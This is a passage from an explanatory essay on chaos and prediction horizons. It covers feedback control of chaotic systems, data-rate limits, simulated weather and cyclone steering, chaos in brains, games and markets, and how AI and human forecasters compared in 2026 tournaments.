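The method fails if the machine acts too rarely. If it corrects the path only at every third bounce, a 0.1 mm deviation grows to 12.5 mm before the next correction, more than half the radius of a disk. The method also fails if the magnet is too weak. If the magnet can move the ball by at most 0.3 mm, it reduces a 0.5 mm deviation to 0.2 mm, but the next bounce increases it to 1 mm. The magnet then reduces it to 0.7 mm, the following bounce increases it to 3.5 mm, and the deviation keeps growing. In general, if deviations grow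 by a factor G per step and the largest possible push is U, the agent can recover only from deviations smaller than GU/(G − 1).

Fusion researchers depend on fast control of this kind. In a tokamak, magnetic fields hold a plasma hotter than the centre of the Sun, and a plasma stretched vertically for better performance would quickly drift into the wall if nobody corrected it. In 2022, researchers from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center let a neural network run the 19 control coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, with new commands 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma's position and shape. (The drift is a simple instability, not chaos in the strict sense. The turbulence inside the plasma is much harder to predict, but the controller does not need to follow it eddy by eddy.)

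Expert pinball players can trap the ball on a flipper. Errors stop growing while the ball is at rest, so the next shot starts with a small error again. AI Impacts calls the result a pretty boring game, and guesses that designers made some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

### How much measurement control needs

In simple cases, the *data-rate theorem* gives the exact amount of information that a controller needs. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, state it for linear systems, in which deviations grow by fixed factors. A controller can stabilise such a system if, and only if,

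R > the sum of log₂|η| over all unstable directions

R is the number of bits per step that reach the controller, and |η| is the factor by which deviations in one direction grow at each step.

The pinball has a single growth factor of 5, so the controller needs more than log₂(5), or about 2.32, bits per bounce. Each bounce makes the range of possible positions five times wider, and a message of R bits can identify which of 2^R equal parts of that range contains the ball. With two bits per bounce, the uncertainty grows by a factor of 5/4 each time, so after 20 bounces it is about 87 times larger. With three bits, the factor is 5/8 and the uncertainty shrinks. Seven bits every three bounces are just enough, since 2⁷ is 128, slightly more than 5³, which is 125.

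A forecaster loses information about the ball at exactly this rate. To predict its path 3,000 bounces ahead, they would need about 7,000 bits in the initial measurement, or 2,100 decimal digits. A controller needs about as many bits in total, but receives two or three at each bounce, when they are still easy to measure. If the ball travels at 1 metre per second and bounces 20 times a second, the controller needs 46 bits per second, a tiny fraction of what an ordinary camera delivers.

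The requirement is stricter when the connection is unreliable. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, extended the theorem to links whose capacity fluctuates and to disturbances of any size. A sufficient average rate no longer guarantees control, because errors grow so much while capacity is low. Suppose the pinball machine gets perfect readings but loses a fraction p of them at random. Every lost reading multiplies the squared error by 25, so the average squared error stays finite only if 25p is less than 1, which means losing fewer than 4 per cent of the readings.

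In *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014), the data rate needed to stabilize a system depends on how uncertain the controller is about the system's parameters, as well as on how unstable the system is.

In nonlinear systems, which include all chaotic ones, the amount of data needed for control depends on the goal. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) distinguishes holding a system at a point, keeping it within a region, and bringing it back from anywhere. The formula also applies directly to holding a nonlinear system at a point. Keeping a system within a region can take much less data. Keeping the number in Lorenz's doubling rule between 0 and 1 takes none, because the rule never takes it outside that range.

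An agent can also lower the requirement by changing the system. Shaking the pivot of an upside-down pendulum up and down fast enough keeps it upright, even though nothing measures which way it is leaning. The shaking keeps small deviations from growing.

### Small pushes that work with the chaos

In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small adjustments can be enough to control a chaotic system. Among its irregular trajectories, a typical chaotic system has infinitely many that repeat exactly. All of these are unstable, so the system never stays on one by itself, but it eventually comes close to each of them. Their method is to wait until the system is close to the desired one, then make a small adjustment in every cycle to keep it there. In the same year, William Ditto and colleagues used the method to hold a chaotically swaying metal ribbon in a regular motion.

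Lorenz's doubling rule has a simple trajectory of this kind. Two thirds is above one half, so the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2, which gives two thirds again. If a number is slightly off two thirds, its distance from two thirds doubles at each step. Suppose an agent can measure the number to within a millionth and nudge it by up to a thousandth. The number falls within a thousandth of two thirds about once in 500 steps, and the agent can wait for this without a forecast. One nudge brings it to within a millionth of two thirds, and after that, nudges of up to three millionths keep it there.

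If the agent can also forecast, it doesn't have to wait 500 steps. Ten doublings spread the outcomes of the possible nudges across the whole range, as in the earlier example of choosing a nudge by simulation, so at least one nudge brings the state to two thirds at step 10. The agent's error is still small enough at that point for small repeated nudges to keep the state there.

Researchers call this *targeting*, and Troy Shinbrot and colleagues demonstrated it on a metal ribbon in 1992. NASA had already used a similar idea in the early 1980s, when its controllers sent the probe ISEE-3 past the Moon several times so that the Moon's gravity turned small engine burns into large changes of course. The controllers tracked and corrected the probe's path along the way, and it reached the comet Giacobini–Zinner in 1985.

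Agents with modest goals can sometimes succeed with pushes weaker than the disturbances they face. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) considers a version of Lorenz's three-variable system that moves chaotically for a while and then falls into one of several final states. The controller's goal was only to prevent that fall, whatever path the system took. In one test, a control of at most 0.055 at each step was enough to withstand disturbances of up to 0.080. The control could be smaller because the controller only had to move the system to the nearest point in a set of safe states, not cancel each disturbance. From any safe state, the controller can return the system to the set after any allowed disturbance.

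### One tiny nudge and the far future

These successes raise the bolder possibility that, if tiny differences decide the distant future of a chaotic system, a sufficiently intelligent agent could steer it with a single tiny nudge.

The difficulty is that the nudge and the agent's error grow at the same rate. After time t, a nudge of size ε has changed the state by about εe^(λt), while the error has grown to δe^(λt). The ratio between them is still ε/δ. To steer the system, the nudge must have grown to the size of the change the agent wants, C, before the error exceeds the tolerance, Δ. The target time therefore has to satisfy

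(1/λ) ln(C/ε) ≤ t ≤ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The right-hand side is the prediction horizon. A suitable time exists only if ε/δ is at least C/Δ. A change C smaller than the tolerance Δ would hardly be worth making, so the nudge ε has to be at least as large as the initial error δ.

Suppose the agent wants to move the number in the doubling rule by 0.5, to within 0.05, and knows the starting number to within a millionth. A nudge of a thousandth works for any target from step 9 to step 15. A nudge of a hundred-thousandth is about the smallest that works. A nudge of a millionth doesn't move the number by 0.5 until step 19, more than three steps after the agent stops being able to predict the number to within 0.05.

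A smaller nudge still shifts the odds slightly, but past the horizon it gives no advantage. A butterfly's flap may determine whether a tornado forms next month, but it is as likely to prevent one as to cause one, and nobody can tell which. Takemasa Miyoshi, a weather prediction specialist at Japan's RIKEN institute, acknowledges the problem in *A duality principle for chaotic systems*, writing that the difference becomes large enough "only after the predictable range".

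Other agents can also undo a nudge while it is small. Suppose the planner nudges the doubling rule by 0.001, and a rival wants it to continue on its original course. A rival that notices one step later has to push back by 0.002. The required push grows to 0.032 after five steps and about 0.5 after nine. The rival needs to measure and act sooner, with an error smaller than the nudge, but it can do this without being more intelligent than the planner or forecasting as far ahead. A rival could also add small random disturbances, which would raise the planner's noise floor.

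### Steering simulated weather

An agent that nudges a system repeatedly, taking new measurements in between, can steer it with nudges no larger than the error. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, showed this with Lorenz's three-variable model, whose trajectory circles one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular intervals. They aimed to keep the trajectory in one wing.

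One simulation stood in for nature. The controller received only noisy measurements of it, taken every eight time steps, with a typical error of 1.41 in each variable. It combined these measurements with its forecasts to estimate the state to within about 0.32. After each measurement, it ran three simulations forward by four circuits of a wing, or about 300 steps. If any of them switched wings, the controller gave the simulated nature a small push at each of the next seven steps. It set the direction of the pushes from the difference between a simulation that switched and one that did not.

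Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials of 8,000 steps for each push size. When the controller pushed all three variables, pushes of 0.02 nearly always failed, while pushes of 0.03 or 0.05 kept nature in one wing in 39 of the 40 trials. Pushes of 0.5 succeeded in about half the trials. Random pushes were ineffective. Control also rarely worked with forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits, probably because a switch takes 2.3 circuits on average.

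The controller looked four circuits ahead and kept the system in one wing for more than a hundred circuits. The successful pushes of 0.05 were less than a sixth of the error in the estimated state, which was about 0.32. But seven of them in the same direction add up to 0.35, slightly more than the error, and the controller could repeat them after the next measurement. Their effect accumulated, while the error kept returning to about the same size. When Miyoshi and Sun left out the pushes that had not prevented a switch on their own, control with small pushes became much less effective.

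Later studies had other goals and used larger models. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small pushes to avoid extreme values in a ring of variables that imitates weather around a circle of latitude. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) used an eight-variable version of the same model and changed the strength of its driving force. The controller kept the system close to the set of states it had visited before the change. This preserved the system's usual behaviour without fixing its state at any particular time.

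Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, used a realistic weather model with grid boxes 5 km wide. They criticise earlier simulations of storm control for treating one long run as the known future and comparing it with a modified copy, which in effect gave the controller unlimited foresight. Their own controller received only simulated observations. Every hour for three days, it used 100 one-hour forecasts to select where to remove water vapour near the sea surface.

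The storm weakened in five of six experiments, which differed in how selective the controller was about where to act. In the more selective ones, it mostly removed moisture about 250 km from the storm's centre, which weakened the thunderstorms around the eye. Sawada and colleagues estimate that each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with around 100,000 for an earlier proposal to cool the sea. But they tested a single idealised storm, and the controller had extremely good observations and no model error, because its forecasts came from the same model as the "real" storm. The interventions would also have required cutting evaporation from the sea by roughly 25 to 50 per cent, in places that changed from hour to hour, and they do not claim that anyone could do this today.

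Miyoshi argues that forecasting and control are symmetric. Forecasters use observations to pull a simulation towards nature, and a controller uses interventions to pull nature towards a chosen simulation. The controller has the advantage of choosing a target that is easier to follow than the natural course. But the symmetry is incomplete, because, as Miyoshi points out in *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect* (2026), pushing only the third variable of Lorenz's model is enough to control it, while observing only that variable is not enough to track it. RIKEN hopes the principle will one day help people steer real weather towards a scenario in which a typhoon causes no damage.

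A second asymmetry is more serious for that hope. Forecasters can correct a simulated atmosphere everywhere at once, and nobody can do the same to the real one. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, therefore asks how long a controller can keep one region on a chosen course while everything around it runs free. Deviations outside the region keep growing and flow in across its edge. He estimates the time as

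(1/λ) ln((γ + λ)e₁/(b e₂))

Here γ is the rate at which the controller reduces deviations inside the region, λ is the rate at which they grow outside, and b measures how strongly the surroundings affect the region. The initial differences between the natural state and the target are e₁ inside the region and e₂ outside.

This is the same logarithmic law, with control strength in place of measurement precision. Once γ is much larger than λ, making the controller ten times stronger adds only 2.3 Lyapunov times. Sawada tested the estimate on a two-dimensional version of the flame equation, with a target region covering about 0.4 per cent of the area. With enough devices spread over the whole area, the controller could hold the system to its target. With the same density of devices in the target region alone, it could do so only briefly. The duration varied greatly across the 100 starting states,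 and the formula explained only part of this variation. The best targets differed from the system's natural course almost entirely inside the target region. This favours small, isolated storms as targets over parts of large weather systems.

### Goals that replanning rescues and goals it does not

Replanning makes a goal achievable, however distant, if every decision the goal depends on can wait until the relevant effects are less than T away, and if the agent can still correct the deviations it finds then. In the table, "detail" means anything a baseline forecast cannot determine.

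| Goal | Does replanning rescue it? |
|---|---|
| Keep a plasma or a spacecraft within set limits | Yes, while the controller keeps running |
| Reach a destination when the route can change on the way | Yes, if no step commits the agent further ahead than T |
| Use a favourable detail, such as three dry days, whenever it comes | Yes |
| Produce a particular detail beyond T with one push now | No |
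| Choose now, for good, between options that differ only in details beyond T | No |
| Keep one part of an open system on a chosen course | For a limited time, which grows only with the logarithm of control strength |
| Announce today which corrections the agent will make after T | No |

A baseline forecast is enough to make some irreversible choices. For example, a town can sensibly build a flood wall without knowing the date of any future storm.

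Harder cases arise when a correctable situation becomes uncorrectable. There may be little warning before a lake tips from clear to murky. If the warning comes a month ahead and reducing the pollution takes a year, replanning every day doesn't help, so the manager has to keep the lake well away from the tipping point, relying on probabilities alone. A controller failure creates the same problem. If the pinball machine's magnet fails, a deviation of 0.1 mm grows to the radius of a disk in just over three bounces, so any repair has to take less than a fifth of a second.

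## Whether human affairs have a prediction horizon of this kind

Weather forecasters can calculate from their equations how fast errors grow. There are no generally accepted equations for a person, a market or an election, so researchers have to look for chaos in records of what people do, or in simplified models. They can also check how far ahead anyone has successfully forecast real events.

### Why chaos is hard to tell from noise

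A researcher who has a record of a system but not its equations can search the record for near-repeats, moments when the system was in almost the same state as at some earlier time. The researcher can then compare what followed each moment. In a chaotic system, the two sequences stay similar for a while and then separate exponentially. If random shocks drive the system, the gap opens immediately and then widens more slowly.

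Near-repeats are very rare in a system with many variables. Suppose any two moments have a one-in-ten chance of matching closely in each variable. Fifty years of monthly records contain 600 moments, or about 180,000 pairs. With three independent variables, about 180 of those pairs match in all three. With ten independent variables, the record would have to cover nearly 12,000 years before we could expect a single match, and no economy keeps the same rules for that long.

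Measurement error makes the test even harder. A record accurate to 1 per cent of the system's range cannot show the growth of errors smaller than that, and an error of 1 per cent can double fewer than seven times before it fills the range. With so few doublings, it is hard to tell exponential growth from other kinds.

Chaos can also be impossible to detect from a record. Suppose someone runs Lorenz's doubling rule and writes down only whether each number is above or below one half. For almost every starting number, the result has exactly the statistics of a series of fair coin tosses, so no analysis would reveal the simple rule that produced it, however long the record is.

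### Neurons and whole brains

The best evidence of chaos in people comes from nerve cells, because experimenters can vary the conditions and watch what changes. *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) surveys this work, relying largely on a 2003 review by Korn and Faure. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for a patch of squid nerve have four variables and can produce steady, periodic or chaotic activity. Experiments showed similar behaviour, though some of the stimulation was far from natural. In one connected group of guinea pig neurons, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

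An experiment on the retina gives especially convincing evidence of chaos. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, the response becomes chaotic, and people say that the light flickers. Chaos theory predicts this sequence of doublings, so the researchers did not have to rely on a statistical test of a noisy record.

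Evidence from the whole brain is much less clear. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the head, and each electrode picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. Some papers find signs of chaos in normal EEGs, while others show that certain kinds of noise produce the same signs. If normal activity is chaotic, it involves many variables, and near-repeats are hardest to find in systems of that kind.

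Epileptic seizures are an exception. According to AI Impacts, brain activity during a seizure is clearly chaotic and involves few variables. Errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so a forecast that started with a thousandth of the largest acceptable error would therefore stay useful for only three to five seconds. Yet the average Lyapunov exponent starts to fall minutes before a seizure, which can help doctors predict it.

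According to Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos*, many scientists leave chaos out of their models of the brain because it would let noise spread and corrupt the information the brain has to store and transmit. But erratic behaviour can be useful. As a hunting bat approaches a moth, the neurons that control the moth's flight fire more and more erratically, which makes the moth harder to catch.

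None of this gives a prediction horizon for human choices, because a detail that is unpredictable after a few seconds may make no difference to what a person does all year. Nobody could predict which of a commuter's neurons will fire at eight o'clock tomorrow morning, but her colleagues know which train she will be on.

Controlling a person's brain in detail would be harder than predicting her train, and far harder than persuading her to buy a ticket. AI Impacts argues that a controller would have to make corrections faster than the Lyapunov time, using the same kind of signal as the disturbances that chaos amplifies. Nobody outside her brain can correct disturbances that start among the atoms inside it, but somebody might be able to correct them if they come mainly from her surroundings.

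### Traffic, games and markets

Chaos can also arise from interactions between people. AI Impacts finds some of the clearest evidence in traffic, which engineers can model as a fluid. Flow rates can vary chaotically, and engineers try to design roads to prevent this.

Competition may be another source of chaos in human affairs. Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer (2013) simulated pairs of players who repeatedly played a game with many possible moves and randomly chosen payoffs. Each player gradually came to favour the moves that had worked best. In some games the players settled into a single stable pattern, in others they settled into one of a great many, and in a third group their strategies kept changing chaotically. Chaos tended to occur when one player's gain was the other's loss and both had long memories. It often involved so many variables that the play was effectively random. Yuzuru Sato,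 Eizo Akiyama and Farmer had earlier found chaos even in players learning rock-paper-scissors.

In these models, the players' own learning creates the unpredictability, without any outside shock. Payoffs in the chaotic games also changed in bursts separated by calm periods, as prices do in financial markets. That resemblance is only suggestive, because models with random shocks can produce bursts too. The players also follow a fixed learning rule, but real competitors can notice a pattern and change how they learn. The simulations measure time in rounds of play, so they don't show whether a real rivalry becomes unpredictable after a week or a decade.

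Prices can be unpredictable without chaos. If traders know that a share will be worth more next month, they buy it now, and the price rises at once. After that, it changes mainly in response to unexpected news. For this reason, AI Impacts thinks markets are probably better understood as *anti-inductive*, meaning that a pattern tends to disappear once people trade on it.

Weather doesn't change because someone has forecast it, so its horizon is the same for everyone with the same data and model. In a market, the horizon depends on what rivals know, because a trader who alone sees a pattern can profit from it until others catch up. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the AI forecasting company Preseen, expects this to happen on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems will soon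 dominate them and leave little profit for ordinary bettors.

### What Swedish test scores show about leaders

Barak and Edelman offer more indirect evidence for their claim that superior intelligence helps less with long-term plans. They argue that if leading a company or country depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in cognitive ability, about three standard deviations above average. They compare this with Swedish army entrance test scores from Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues' study of men in elite occupations.

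| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Doctors score higher than mayors and all three groups of chief executives. But among the chief executives, both scores and pay rise with company size. Running a large company probably doesn't require shorter-term planning than running a small one, so this part of the table doesn't fit the argument well.

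A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that if a job requires anything besides intelligence, selecting for those other traits will lower the average intelligence of the people hired. Suppose companies choose the best one in a thousand candidates by adding up several independent and equally important traits. If intelligence is the only trait, the people chosen average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. With two traits the figure is 2.4, and with 16 it is 0.84, almost the same as for the heads of large companies. Yet in all these cases, a more intelligent candidate is better than one who is otherwise identical.

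AI Impacts similarly argues that a trade-off between intelligence and another useful skill, such as charisma, would explain the Swedish scores. The scores may also reflect how people enter each profession, since medical schools select students largely by academic results, while mayors are chosen by voters.

Barak and Edelman doubt that companies would do better with more intelligent chief executives, since companies that pay so much could presumably hire them already. This is a reasonable argument about the people available, but it doesn't extend to a machine that could read every document a large company produces. The scores are very weak evidence of a prediction horizon, because they compare people who differ by about a standard deviation and don't measure how far ahead anyone could plan.

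### Growth without a nearby bound

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected in a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay that it misapplies chaos theory. A typical chaotic system stays within bounds and, over the long run, spends the same share of its time in each region of possible states wherever it starts, so an early advantage eventually disappears. But resources and technology have no upper bound on any scale that matters yet, and economic output and technical knowledge have grown for a long time without settling into a fixed distribution. Kosoy concludes that an AI could have plenty of room to plan further ahead than people do.

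A simple model shows what difference this makes. Two companies grow by compounding, and independent random shocks typically change each one's size by about 20 per cent a year. In one version, company A starts twice as large as company B, and both grow at the same average rate. In the other, they start at the same size, but A grows about two percentage points a year faster on average.

| Years | Chance that A is larger, if it started twice as large | Chance that A is larger, if it grows faster |
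|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 53% |
| 10 | 78% | 59% |
| 30 | 67% | 65% |
| 100 | 60% | 76% |
| 300 | 56% | 89% |

In a typical bounded chaotic system, both columns would fall to a fixed baseline soon after the horizon. Here a head start loses importance only slowly as the shocks accumulate. A lasting advantage in growth matters more over time, because its effect grows in proportion to time while the effect of the shocks grows only with the square root of time. A planner can therefore see that faster growth is worth having without predicting any of the shocks.

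In reply, Barak divides the future into a trend and a chaotic part. The trend keeps moving, but a fairly simple baseline forecast can predict it. The chaotic part amounts to noise over long periods, so complicated strategies gain nothing from it. Kosoy answers that events happen on many timescales at once, and that a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what it should do now.

The reply seems right about forecasting but less convincing about action. An observer may need only a simple formula to predict that an economy will grow by 2 per cent a year, but an agent that invents a better battery changes who benefits from that growth and perhaps the rate itself. Kosoy's objection also has a weakness, because it holds only if an advantage in growth lasts. Rivals copy inventions and governments break up monopolies. If they do so reliably, the leader's *share* of resources may behave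 like a bounded quantity even while the total keeps growing.

### How fast forecasts of world events lose accuracy

Forecasting tournaments offer more direct evidence, because forecasters give probabilities for real events and organisers score them. The Hindustan Times, in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues. The study found that the most successful participants, known as *superforecasters*, could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably when predicting 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could when predicting 60 days ahead.

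So skill extended the useful range of forecasts by 240 days, but we can't tell from this how fast errors grow. If they grew exponentially with a Lyapunov time of 30 days, the superforecasters would have needed a starting error about 3,000 times smaller than everyone else's. With a Lyapunov time of a year, a starting error half as large would have been enough. If errors instead grew in proportion to time, the superforecasters' errors would only have had to grow a fifth as fast. The second and third explanations are more plausible than the first, since both groups could read much the same news, but we can't tell from the comparison which is right.

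Forecasts become much worse over years. Philip Tetlock, whose research led to these tournaments, reported that in his earlier study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Barak and Edelman quote his advice to concentrate on questions that are neither "clocklike", meaning simple rules can answer them, nor "cloud-like", meaning they are unanswerable however hard forecasters try. But forecasters often can't tell in advance which questions are cloud-like.

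Some slow developments remain partly predictable for longer. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined judgments that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, so the results are weak evidence about fast-moving ones such as elections, but they suggest that human affairs have no single horizon.

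Another long-range project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 169 people in 2022. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists in each subject were about equally accurate overall. Both groups may have been close to the limit of what anyone could know three years ahead, or both may have been missing the same information.

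### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have recently caught up with good human forecasters over periods of weeks and months. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that they could overtake its general community by April and its selected professionals, the Pros, by mid-2027. As late as May, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reported that the Pros had beaten AI systems by a large margin in all four of the quarterly comparisons it covered. It also warned that most claims of parity came from *backtesting*, in which an AI forecasts events that have already happened.

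A team of the best AI systems nearly matched ten professional forecasters in the tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. The 99 questions were about events due within months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the AI team scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. An AI team had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the 2026 questions, but the AI team often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system.

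In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim about the institute's own continuous test. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench combines questions from prediction markets with others generated automatically from databases, including ones on armed conflict and share prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped forecasting two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the objection is fair.

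The market price, which ForecastBench gives to its forecasters on market questions, is a harder standard to beat. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the results as of 11 August, when 527 human and AI forecasters had taken part. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after correcting for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because, if 527 forecasters were all exactly as good as the price, about 26 would still appear to beat it by chance in a test with a 5% false positive rate.

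On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times. AI systems also finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours, using a couple of thousand dollars of data and computing. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the winner of such a large contest is usually partly lucky. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen had already compared recent tournament results to exhibition matches, though he now thinks AI systems are close to human performance.

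Hardly any of this evidence shows how AI accuracy changes with lead time. The cup covers only four months, and the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly the shortest-range ones, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. (The "time horizon" that researchers report for AI agents measures the length of the tasks they can complete, not how far ahead they can predict.)

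These contests also mostly leave out conditional questions, such as what would happen if a planner took a certain action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters.

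### Ignorance or a limit

Forecasts of human affairs get worse with lead time, but chaos is only one possible cause. Random shocks, missing data, a poor understanding of how people behave, or people changing their plans after hearing the forecast would have the same effect. Better data or better theories could remove some of these errors, whereas chaos would make each further extension of the forecast harder to achieve.

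The recent near-tie between people and machines does not show that both have reached a limit. The AI team's score rose by almost 19 points in about a year, so the 2026 tournament may have taken place just as the machines matched people and were still improving. If machines become much better forecasters than superforecasters, much of what superforecasters missed was predictable. The Hindustan Times suggests that improving AI could in this way reveal how much of the future is unknowable rather than merely unknown.

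Even a long plateau would be hard to interpret, because AI systems and people rely on many of the same public sources, and their accuracy could level off simply because nobody had collected the necessary facts. A better test would score the same forecasters on the same kinds of question one month, one year and five years ahead, then give some of them much better information. If errors grow exponentially, each tenfold improvement in the starting information should extend the useful forecasting range by about the same amount of time. If the extra information brings a much larger gain, the earlier limit came from missing information.

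Astral Codex Ten describes a possible test of long-range forecasting skill that avoids the five-year wait for each result. Researchers would remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI and ask it to forecast them. This couldn't show what would have happened if some small detail had been different, because nobody can rerun an election the way meteorologists rerun a weather model in twin experiments.

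Researchers can, however, rerun a game. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations, to test conditional forecasts. Its researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and observe how often each outcome follows. They could use the same method to measure how quickly two almost identical games diverge, and so estimate Freeciv's prediction horizon. This would not show whether real countries diverge at a similar rate.
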